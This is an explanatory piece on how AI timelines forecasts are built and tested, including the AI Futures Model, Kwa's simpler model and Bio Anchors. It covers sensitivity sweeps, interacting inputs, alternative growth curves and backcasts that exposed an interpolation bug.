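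The doubling time entered the benchmarks and gaps model in two places. The simulation used a median of about three months, starting when AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench, at a horizon of 2.5 hours. The forecasters also assumed a doubling time of three months when they estimated how long AI would need to learn to handle very large codebases, a stage titotal puts eight doublings later. Under the 10% rule, a doubling would by then take little more than a month. The two assumptions are inconsistent, and they weaken any sweep of the doubling time because changing the first number leaves the second unchanged.

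A sweep can also mislead if the forecaster records only one summary of each forecast. Titotal compared Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps forecast with a version that had no AI research speedup. The most likely year was the same in both, but the median was four years later without the speedup. A forecaster who recorded only the most likely year would conclude that the speedup made no difference. Titotal suspects that the hand-estimated gaps keep the most likely year from changing.

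### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project put its December 2025 model on a website where people can change the inputs with sliders. The model's milestone is the *Automated Coder* (AC). A company with an AC would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC should arrive before the Superhuman Coder because it does not have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an AC was late 2030.

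The AI Futures Model is much larger than its predecessor. Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in it. He built an alternative with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

The first of the model's three stages covers the automation of coding. The model converts METR's trend of time horizons against release dates into a trend against effective compute, then extends it, using d, until the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold. This gives the effective compute that an AC requires, and the model uses time horizons for nothing else. A logistic curve then gives the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. The model's developers fix this curve at two points, so that it matches their estimate of present *coding uplift* (how much faster engineers work because of AI help) and reaches 100% at the level that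 an AC requires.

From there, progress feeds on itself. Automated coding lets a company run more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute, which automates more of the coding. Experiments also need computing power, so extra coding helps less and less. Kwa set out the equations in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The one that closes the loop can be written as

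growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Research effort is the rate at which a company runs experiments multiplied by how well it chooses them. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

The second stage is about *research taste*, the project's name for judgement in setting directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The model's default setting is that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much research taste as the median researcher. The stage ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), which matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research and development.

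In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without needing human researchers. Progress accelerates most if research taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because each doubling of the AI research speedup then takes less time than the last, even without extra chips or better coding. According to the AI Futures Project, this happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved.

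The developers published a sensitivity analysis that they describe as basic. According to Kwa's notes on it, the date of the AC depends most on d, and also strongly on the present doubling time and the horizon that an AC requires. The time from an AC to superintelligence depends most on how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs could stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including the rate of research progress a company would reach with unlimited coding labour. Kwa attributes that last effect mostly to the developers' uncertainty, since their 90% interval for this input runs from 2.0 to 201. A long bar in a tornado chart can mean that the model's output is sensitive to an input, or just that the forecaster gave the input a very wide range.

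### One value of d, several dates

Kwa wrote that changing d could move the date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The later date comes from setting d to 1, the exponential case. Other people who set d to 1 got earlier dates. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, reported that with his other settings unchanged he got 2034, five years later than with his preferred value of d. He later revised the figure to 2035. A commenter who set d to 1 on the website got 2042. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the slider goes past 1 into subexponential growth, which can push the date arbitrarily far beyond 2049.

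Kokotajlo did not know why Lifland's settings gave such a late date. The horizon each of them requires for an AC probably explains much of it. Kokotajlo's median was 3 years and Lifland's was 125, which Kokotajlo considers excessive.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. The number of months until the AC is then:

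| | AC requires 3 years | AC requires 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.92 | 47 | 55 |
| d = 1 | 76 | 106 |

The higher requirement delays the forecast date by 8 months if d is 0.92 and by 30 months if d is 1, so the two forecasters can get dates two and a half years apart even when both set d to 1.

The gap widens further if progress slows. The AI Futures Model assumes that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers will slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. As a simple example, suppose the growth rate of effective compute halves after five years. Both waits in the top row of the table stay the same because they end before then. In the bottom row, 76 months becomes 92 and 106 becomes 151, so the two forecasters are nearly five years apart.

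The date for a given d also changes when forecasters revise their other inputs. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the present doubling time, to 4.5 months in Lifland's case. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an AC from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, lowering the requirement this way brings the AC forward by three months if d is 0.92 and by nine months if d is 1.

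### When inputs interact

Two inputs *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. From the top left of the table, raising only the requirement adds 8 months and raising only d adds 29. These effects sum to 37 months, but raising both inputs adds 59. The extra 22 months come from the interaction, and a sweep that returns each input to its starting value before changing the next cannot reveal them.

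The result also depends on where the sweep starts. From the bottom right, lowering the requirement to 3 years saves 30 months, almost four times the effect measured from the top left. Two forecasters could sweep the same model over the same ranges and disagree about whether the requirement matters because they have different central estimates of d.

In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the developers answered a question from Kwa by looking for several ways to delay the AC until about 2040. Raising d to 0.99 gave January 2040, and raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. Raising the AC's required horizon to the maximum was not enough alone. Combining it with a d of 0.95 gave July 2038, and adding a doubling time of 6 months gave August 2040. Varying only the horizon requirement from the starting settings would have shown that no permitted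 value could delay the AC until 2040, but this holds only if the other inputs stay fixed.

Kwa asked about another effect of d, which also changed the time from the AC to superintelligence, from 2.7 years at d = 0.90 to more than four years at d = 1. This was puzzling because d is supposed to matter only up to the AC. The developer suspected that d was acting through the AC's date, since a later AC means that the next stages take place when computing power is growing more slowly. In his four runs, the time from the AC to superintelligence was always between four years and one month and four years and three months, although the earliest AC arrived a year and a half before the others.

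That run was also the fastest of the four, and the latest run was the slowest, as we would expect if his explanation is right. He later added that the slope of the coding-automation curve might also contribute, and that separating the two causes would take more work.

Some inputs should not vary alone. The AI Futures Project built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste, because if one is fast, the other probably is too. The results reflect this correlation. The self-improvement loop is at least as strong as in the median case of the project's April 2025 takeoff model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach a Superhuman Coder in 2027. A sweep that speeds up coding but leaves research taste at its median therefore tests a combination that the forecasters consider less likely.

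Kokotajlo had the same doubt about his own test of d. He wrote that if exponential growth is right, he has probably misunderstood what a horizon means and might also have to choose a different requirement for the AC. Kwa has argued that existing evidence may count against the combination behind the 2049 date. If AI gave engineers a noticeable speedup at the start of 2026 and very little a year earlier, automation is rising steeply, and coding would be almost fully automated at a horizon of about 14 years instead of 125. The AI Futures Project replied that there is too little evidence about coding uplift to support this.

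Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, so it does not require a starting point. Its variance-based version divides the variance of the results among the inputs and their interactions. If the four results in the table are equally likely, d alone accounts for 77% of the variance, the horizon requirement alone for 17%, and their interaction for 6%.

Developers of timelines models have published simpler analyses. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 Monte Carlo samples of the Full Takeoff Model, an earlier compute-based model by Tom Davidson, and what it calls a superficial sensitivity analysis. In METR's note, Kwa fixes one input at a time, samples all the others, and plots the median date. This is better than leaving the others at their central values, but the median doesn't show how inputs act in combination. Kwa had to add separately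 that two of his inputs would both have to be high to give a date after 2036. A large set of Monte Carlo samples already contains much of what a variance-based analysis needs. Sorting the samples by one input and comparing the average date in each group gives the share of the variance due to that input alone, but separating the joint shares usually takes more runs.

### What a large or small effect means

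Because d has a large effect, anyone who uses this model needs a good estimate of it. The sweep does not show which value is right, or that the date of the AC is as uncertain as the range in the sweep, 2028 to 2049. A forecaster with strong evidence that d lies between 0.90 and 0.94 could ignore most of that range. Nobody has such evidence, and Kwa concluded that time horizons are too poorly defined to provide it.

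The effect also depends on how the model estimates what an AC requires. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project added a version of its model that extrapolates coding uplift instead of time horizons. The project expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but finds that this matters much less because forecasters have far less uncertainty about how much uplift corresponds to an AC. The threshold is also closer, which further limits how much the shape of the curve can change the date.

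A small effect is reassuring only if there is a good explanation for it. In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and computing power in research hardly changes the date. He explains that both are growing quickly, so it makes little difference which matters more. This is a good explanation, and it also implies that their relative importance could matter a great deal if the supply of chips stopped growing while automation continued. The RE-Bench ceiling had no comparable explanation. Its effect was small because the range did not reach 1.5, and the simulation would not have used it anyway.

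Sweeps also cannot reveal an assumption that has no adjustable input. In the April 2025 model, improving software did not get harder as software improved, so a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project writes that it had not realised it was making this assumption. Varying the existing inputs, singly or together, would not have exposed it, because the equations had no parameter for diminishing returns.

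## Replacing the growth curve or the whole model

To test an assumption that has no parameter, a forecaster has to change the equations, either by fitting a different curve to the same data or by building a different model to answer the same question. If the forecast date then moves by decades, it came mostly from the choice of equation, but if it hardly moves, it did not depend on the part that changed.

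### Two curves through the same data

Titotal fitted two curves to METR's time horizons. Both bend upwards and both have three adjustable numbers. One is the superexponential curve with the 55-month limit. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", accelerates more gently. Its parameters and dates match the formula

H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

with t in years. The exponent is the number of doublings since the starting point in early 2025. At first the horizon doubles every five and a half months, and five years later every 3.8 months, but it never becomes infinite.

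Titotal called the difference in fit negligible. Working out both formulas for several dates shows how small it is, and how fast it grows once the data run out:

| Years from the start | Superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 work-months | 27 hours |
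| 4 | 800 work-years | 5 work-weeks |
| 5 | infinite | 10 work-months |

Over the six years before the start, the two curves are never more than 15% apart, far less than the error bars on METR's measurements. Two years after the start they differ more than threefold, so new measurements could distinguish them. But a forecaster in 2025 had only the top half of the table, and would have expected either an infinite horizon by 2030 or a horizon of a few months, depending on which formula they thought of. Because there were only 11 models to fit, titotal thought METR was right to use a simple exponential.

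Titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why it fits the data or why some of the data should not count. The dates below are for Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work-months and Lifland's of ten work-years:

| Curve | Argument | 1.5 work-months | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | The recent pace is real, each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest models were too weak to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
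| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's median inputs, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | Exponential growth at the pace of 2024 and 2025, after some change such as agent training | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Slow acceleration that fits all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | The recent gains run out and the curve levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

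As of June 2025, when titotal published the curves, the answers therefore ranged from under a year to never. Titotal endorsed none of the curves and did not think them equally likely, so the table shows how widely the answer can vary given the data, not how probable each answer is. Lifland and Jurkovic had also sampled several growth rules, but all of theirs kept rising until they crossed the threshold. The last curve in the table instead levels off at a ceiling, which titotal acknowledged was arbitrary. Any ceiling below about 250 hours would also give an answer of never, while a ceiling of 5,000 hours would let AI pass Jurkovic's threshold but not Lifland's.

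Most of the six curves rest on three assumptions: that present trends will continue, that a superhuman coder is possible in the near future, and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress towards one. The last-gasp curve drops the assumption about trends, but all six keep the one about horizons, because each is a line on METR's graph. An AI might have a very long horizon on METR's tasks and still lack something that a good researcher needs. Testing the assumption about horizons requires a model that doesn't use them.

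### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa built one in February 2026, in about 15 hours, and described it in a research note for METR. It forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate, and its milestone is 99%. Its two equations are

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, and C × S is effective compute. L is human labour and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. As AI takes over these tasks, people move to the remaining 1 − f, so each remaining task gets L ÷ (1 − f) of their labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add to research. Dividing the first equation by S gives the AI Futures Model's rule for the growth rate of software efficiency.

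In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for success rates. The *automation velocity*, v, sets how steep the curve is. To raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

Kwa drew the inputs independently from these ranges, which he called educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from asking around:

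| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then more and more slowly |

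He made three assumptions that he considered conservative. The first is that time horizons do not grow superexponentially, so the model has no d. The second is that AI never automates all of the work, because f approaches 100% without reaching it, whereas the curve in the AI Futures Model approaches 105% and so crosses 100% at some level of ability. The third is that tasks cannot substitute for one another, so the tasks left to people limit the overall pace however fast AI does its share. Automating half the tasks doubles labour productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

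Over Kwa's ranges, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so even that hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. Kwa observed that growth in computing power contributes more to research in his model than growth in labour does.

One of Kwa's choices, multiplying labour and computing power together, pushes towards earlier dates. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, unlimited computing power gives unlimited progress even if labour stays fixed. Lifland found that implausible and had avoided the form in the AI Futures Model. Kwa replied that the choice has little effect because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters.

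The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, though the note gives both the middle and the end of that year. In most runs, research output rises between 300- and 3,000-fold by 2035. A short calculation gives a date close to the median. Using the middle of Kwa's ranges, I find that going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so this increase takes 5.7 years and ends in the autumn of 2031. The model's median is later partly because growth in computing power slows after 2029.

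In the same calculation, the length of the wait depends on automation velocity, v. The wait ends around the start of 2029 if 1/v is 1.5, the lowest value in its range, and in the spring of 2034 if 1/v is 4.2. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find, delay the date most. A β of 0.9 still gives a median of 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

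He went further and wrote that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". By a wall he meant something like growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing else for the laboratories to scale up. This is a large exception, and no run includes such a wall, because labour and computing power each follow a fixed course in every run, and Kwa chose the one for computing power after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's.

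Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output, and said he would probably need other simple models for cases where progress takes longer. The fixed courses explain some of the overconfidence, but drawing the inputs independently probably explains more, because independent draws are rarely all unfavourable at once. If slow automation and steeply diminishing returns have a common cause, such as research being harder than it looks from outside, late dates are more likely than in the simulation.

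Still, the test is informative about d. Changing d in the AI Futures Model could move the date of an Automated Coder by two decades, but Kwa removed both d and time horizons and still got a date in the early 2030s for automating most AI research. That is a broader milestone, since an Automated Coder only has to do the coding. So a forecaster can expect Kwa's date without believing that time horizons grow superexponentially, but does have to believe his figures for how much AI automates now and how quickly that share rises.

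### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

When Kwa published his model, Lifland doubted that measurements of uplift would give narrower ranges than time horizons. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had made coding uplift its favourite anchor for forecasting when an AC would arrive. It also added the revenue of the leading AI company as a third anchor, alongside uplift and time horizons, and compared the dates from all three.

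*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* introduces the uplift anchor with a model that has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast engineers work, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If that part grows exponentially,

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at 5 months each, from August 2026 to May 2028.

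The evidence for these inputs is uneven. For present uplift, a METR study estimated 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in an internal Anthropic employee survey in April 2026 was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. For the doubling time, Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part due to AI grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the comparison, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the median case, the full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 at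 an AC, which the authors lowered to 20.

Raising the threshold from 20 back to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The threshold was the weakest input with time horizons, but with uplift the weakest input is the present value. If present uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the AC arrives in May 2029, and if it is 1.04, in the spring of 2030. If Anthropic's employees are right that it is 4, the AC arrives in September 2027. The uplift anchor therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the curve to its beginning, where experiments can reduce it. This is an improvement, although nobody has yet run a good enough experiment.

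The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the project assumed the index rises about 15 points a year. The authors expected revenue growth to slow, so they used medians of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed what revenue a company would have when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

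All three anchors gave similar dates for an AC. This surprised the authors, who took it as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast than the model's output implied, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

The measurements do have separate weaknesses. METR's tasks may be unlike real work, engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a company's revenue may rise because it raised its prices. None of these would distort all three anchors equally. If the horizon trend were an artefact of METR's tasks, for example, there would be no particular reason to expect revenue data to imply the same date.

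The anchors are otherwise closely related. Each one sets only how much effective compute an AC requires. The rest of the AI Futures Model, including how computing power grows and how coding help speeds up research, is the same for all three. The same people also chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

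The anchors also respond to the same events. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier because METR's horizons were rising faster. They noted that coding agents had meanwhile become far more useful and popular, citing annualised revenue of more than 2.5 billion dollars for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One good year for coding agents raises horizons, survey answers and sales together. If that year was unusual, all three anchors will give dates that are too early for the same reason.

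### Models based on computing power

Another family of models starts with the computing power that goes into training AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as Biological Anchors. She asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how soon companies could afford them. In its simplest form the calculation is

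years = log(operations needed ÷ operations available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor applies to effective compute, so it includes cheaper chips, more spending and better algorithms. Nobody knew how many operations would be enough, so Cotra used several anchors from biology. For some, she started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan. For another, she added up the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Her weighted combination of the anchors gave a median in the early 2050s.

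Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed this forecast in February 2026. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped write AI 2027.) The anchors attracted much of the criticism, but dropping all of them except the one based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel each other out.

The growth factor mattered much more. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers could not yet optimise directly. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard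 tasks than on easy ones, and classifying images had become an easy one. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

With smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the number of operations needed would change either figure by less than two years.

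Cotra's forecast covered a wide range of dates, but she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out the reason. The model had several anchors for how much computation transformative AI would require, but it used single fixed values for the pace of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, which were among its most important inputs.

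Other critics objected to the forecast's structure. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, expected a new method to replace the current one and make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He added that if the current method needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, so the date should be earlier than hers. Single-path forecasts can be too late as well as too early, and he was right that Cotra's was too late, although no such replacement has arrived.

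Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, kept Cotra's approach and added what happens along the way. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents it as a combination of Biological Anchors with earlier economic models of automation. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research, and both bring more effective compute. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI could automate all cognitive work by about 2040. (Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043.)

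An easily missed structural assumption in the model's code makes the effective compute needed for early automation depend on the amount needed for full automation. Users enter the effective compute needed to automate every task, and the ratio between that and the amount needed for 20% of tasks. One formula then sets the requirement for every other level by stretching or squeezing the whole range. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than Davidson assumed, but that 20% automation needs no more than before. The formula then lowers the requirement for 5% automation about twelvefold, so AI reaches 6% automation, the point at which investment surges in the model, about two and a half years earlier. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks should not lower it for the easiest ones. Changing the original inputs cannot remove this effect,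 but rewriting the formula so that the early levels depend only on the 20% requirement does.

In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the effective compute required from Davidson's 10³⁶ operations, which was in line with Biological Anchors, to 2 × 10³². To get this figure, Crox assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending, tried more and less favourable scenarios, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035, and settled on an average of about 2030.

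The date moved by a decade even though the model's structure stayed the same, so the original agreement between Davidson's date and other forecasts of the early 2040s was weak evidence for either. Crox's second change also replaced the requirement drawn from biology with one based on a guess about how much AI can automate today. Kwa's model and the uplift anchor start from similar guesses.

Epoch AI coded Davidson's model and ran its simulations, then later built its own model of the whole economy, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In GATE, investment pays for chips and research, which add effective compute, and effective compute automates tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more investment. GATE also includes several constraints that simpler models lack. Expanding chip production rapidly is very expensive, hardware and software approach physical limits, and the tasks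 that only people can do hold back total output.

The link between computing power and ability is much simpler. As Epoch AI describes it, no tasks are automated until effective compute reaches a lower threshold. The share of tasks automated then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Extra computing power used while an AI is running counts in addition to training. Epoch AI does not specify which tasks are automated first or why a given amount of computing power should be enough to automate the last one.

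### When the models share a premise

Cotra's, Davidson's, Epoch AI's and Kwa's models, and all three versions of the AI Futures Model, assume that enough effective compute will produce the ability in question. They differ on how much is enough and how quickly it will arrive, and some include many reasons for delay. But in all of them, the ability eventually appears as long as effective compute keeps growing.

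Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, calls this premise the scaling hypothesis and found that many published forecasts, including Cotra's, rely on it. Most of the recent median forecasts it collected in 2024 were for 10 to 40 years ahead. The group advised caution about the similarity, partly because forecasters read one another's work and may copy its conclusions. It also mentioned Platt's Law, the observation that people tend to predict advanced AI about 30 years ahead whatever year it is.

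Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share a premise, because averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce the error that the premise causes. Suppose three models each have an error of their own, typically two years, and share another error of the same size. Each model's total error is then typically 2.8 years, and averaging the three reduces it only to 2.3. If the whole error were separate in each model, averaging would reduce it to 1.6. The differences between the three dates also reveal only the separate errors. If those happened to be zero, the models would agree exactly and all be wrong by the shared error, typically two years.

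The three anchors of August 2026 soon provided an example. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from a METR report that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by then. The team could not determine the reason for the discrepancy. But all three anchors had fed into the same equations for turning coding help into faster research, so their agreement on the date of an AC could not have exposed a mistake in those equations.

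In the same update, the authors compared several new simple models, most of which put a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These models are less alike than the three anchors were. One extrapolates research taste, another uses employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and another uses Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated. But most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, so a flaw in its reporting could make several of the dates earlier at once.

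Agreement between models is more informative when the models differ on the premise in question. Kwa's result helps test the assumption of superexponential time horizons because his model does not include them, but it reveals little about whether computing power will keep growing, because he assumed that it would. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI has improved fairly predictably with effective compute since 2020, which supports the scaling hypothesis, but another compute-based model would not add to that evidence. A useful comparison would need a model in which effective compute keeps growing but some ability still fails to appear, along with an explanation of why progress stops where it does. Titotal's last-gasp curve shows what such a forecast would look like, but its ten-hour ceiling is unexplained.

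## Running the model backwards over past data

A *backcast* runs a forecasting model backwards and compares the result with what happened. This is usually possible because the same rule can be applied in both directions. For example, a rule that doubles a time horizon every five months into the future halves it for every five months into the past. A backcast takes little work and can expose a bad equation years before the forecast date.

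The test assumes that nothing is special about the day the simulation starts. As titotal pointed out, someone who had started the same simulation in 2022 should get the same answer about how much faster research became between 2022 and 2025. Forecasters can easily break this condition without noticing if they choose one value for today and another for the milestone, draw a curve between them, and never check where the curve goes before today.

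Benchmarks and gaps had this kind of problem. At Lifland's median values, the horizon reaches 2.5 hours after about 1.8 years, when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Extending the assumed three-month doubling time backwards gives a horizon of about one minute in early 2025, when the measured figure was 15 minutes. Titotal compared this to AI progress freezing for two years and then continuing as before. The AI Futures Project replied that the two horizons are not comparable, because the 2.5 hours refers to the working time of top experts, who are faster than the people METR timed. It suggested correcting by perhaps a factor of five, which raises the one minute to five, a third of the measured figure. The project agrees that the exponential fits poorly.

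### The speed of research in 2022

A more damaging backcast concerned the AI research speedup. In the simulation, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by

V = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P)

Here m₀ is the speedup at the start, about 1.1 in the median case, and m₁ is the speedup when the Superhuman Coder arrives, which Jurkovic put at 5.5. P is the total progress required and p is the progress made so far, both in months at the 2024 pace. The overall pace is the average of V and 1, because computing power gets no speedup.

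Titotal ran the simulation with a negative time step. Stepping back one day makes p negative, which lowers V, so the day before that contributes slightly less progress. Repeating this back to 2022 gives a speed of about 0.6, compared with 1.1 today, which would mean that AI progress had already become far faster in three years. Titotal put the increase at 66%, although going from 0.6 to 1.1 is an increase of 83%. The figures probably differ because the 0.6 is the overall pace, which is 1.05 at the start of the simulation. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the overall pace at the start of 2022 is about 0.63 in a superexponential draw and 0.69 in an exponential one, so the increases to 1.05 are 67% and 52%.

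In the write-up by Lifland and Jurkovic, Jurkovic estimated that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster than it would have been without them. This estimate covers only algorithms, so it is fairer to compare it with V. In the same backcast, V rises from about 0.26 or 0.38 in 2022 to 1.1 in 2025, roughly a three- to fourfold increase. The gap between the model and its own forecaster's estimate is therefore much larger than it appears from titotal's percentages.

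Titotal thought the forecasters had entered the estimate as a starting value of 1.1 and assumed that was enough. But 1.1 has to be compared with the values before it, which the formula put below 1. Titotal calculated that the formula could give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a Superhuman Coder sped up research by a factor of just 1.17, so it was easier to conclude that the formula was wrong.

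### The interpolation bug

The equation was wrong, and Lifland had not meant to use it. The AI Futures Project explains that he wanted only the part that AI adds, 0.1 at the start, to grow by a constant proportion, because he thought that going from an X% speedup to a 2X% speedup is about equally hard for every X. The code instead applied the constant proportion to the whole number. With Lifland's medians, and with x as the share of the required progress already made, the two formulas are

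published: V = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

intended: V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

| Share of the way to a Superhuman Coder | Published | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| −25% | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas give the right values at the start and at the end, so comparing those values with the forecasters' estimates would not have revealed the bug. The backcast revealed it because it covered dates outside the period between those two points. A speedup of 0.40 would mean that AI had made researchers less than half as fast, at a time when they hardly used it.

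Correcting only the formula moved the median date of the Superhuman Coder in the time-horizon extension about nine months later. A rough calculation gives a similar shift of eight months. If the Superhuman Coder requires 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, it arrives after 31 months under the published formula and after 39 under the intended one. Every draw in the simulation used the faulty formula, so the forecast's wide range of dates did not account for the error.

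The AI Futures Project admits that the original write-ups were too vague to prove what Lifland had intended. Its best evidence is that the code stored each speedup with 1 subtracted, which would have been a strange choice for the published formula. The intended formula also makes more sense, because it can never fall below 1.

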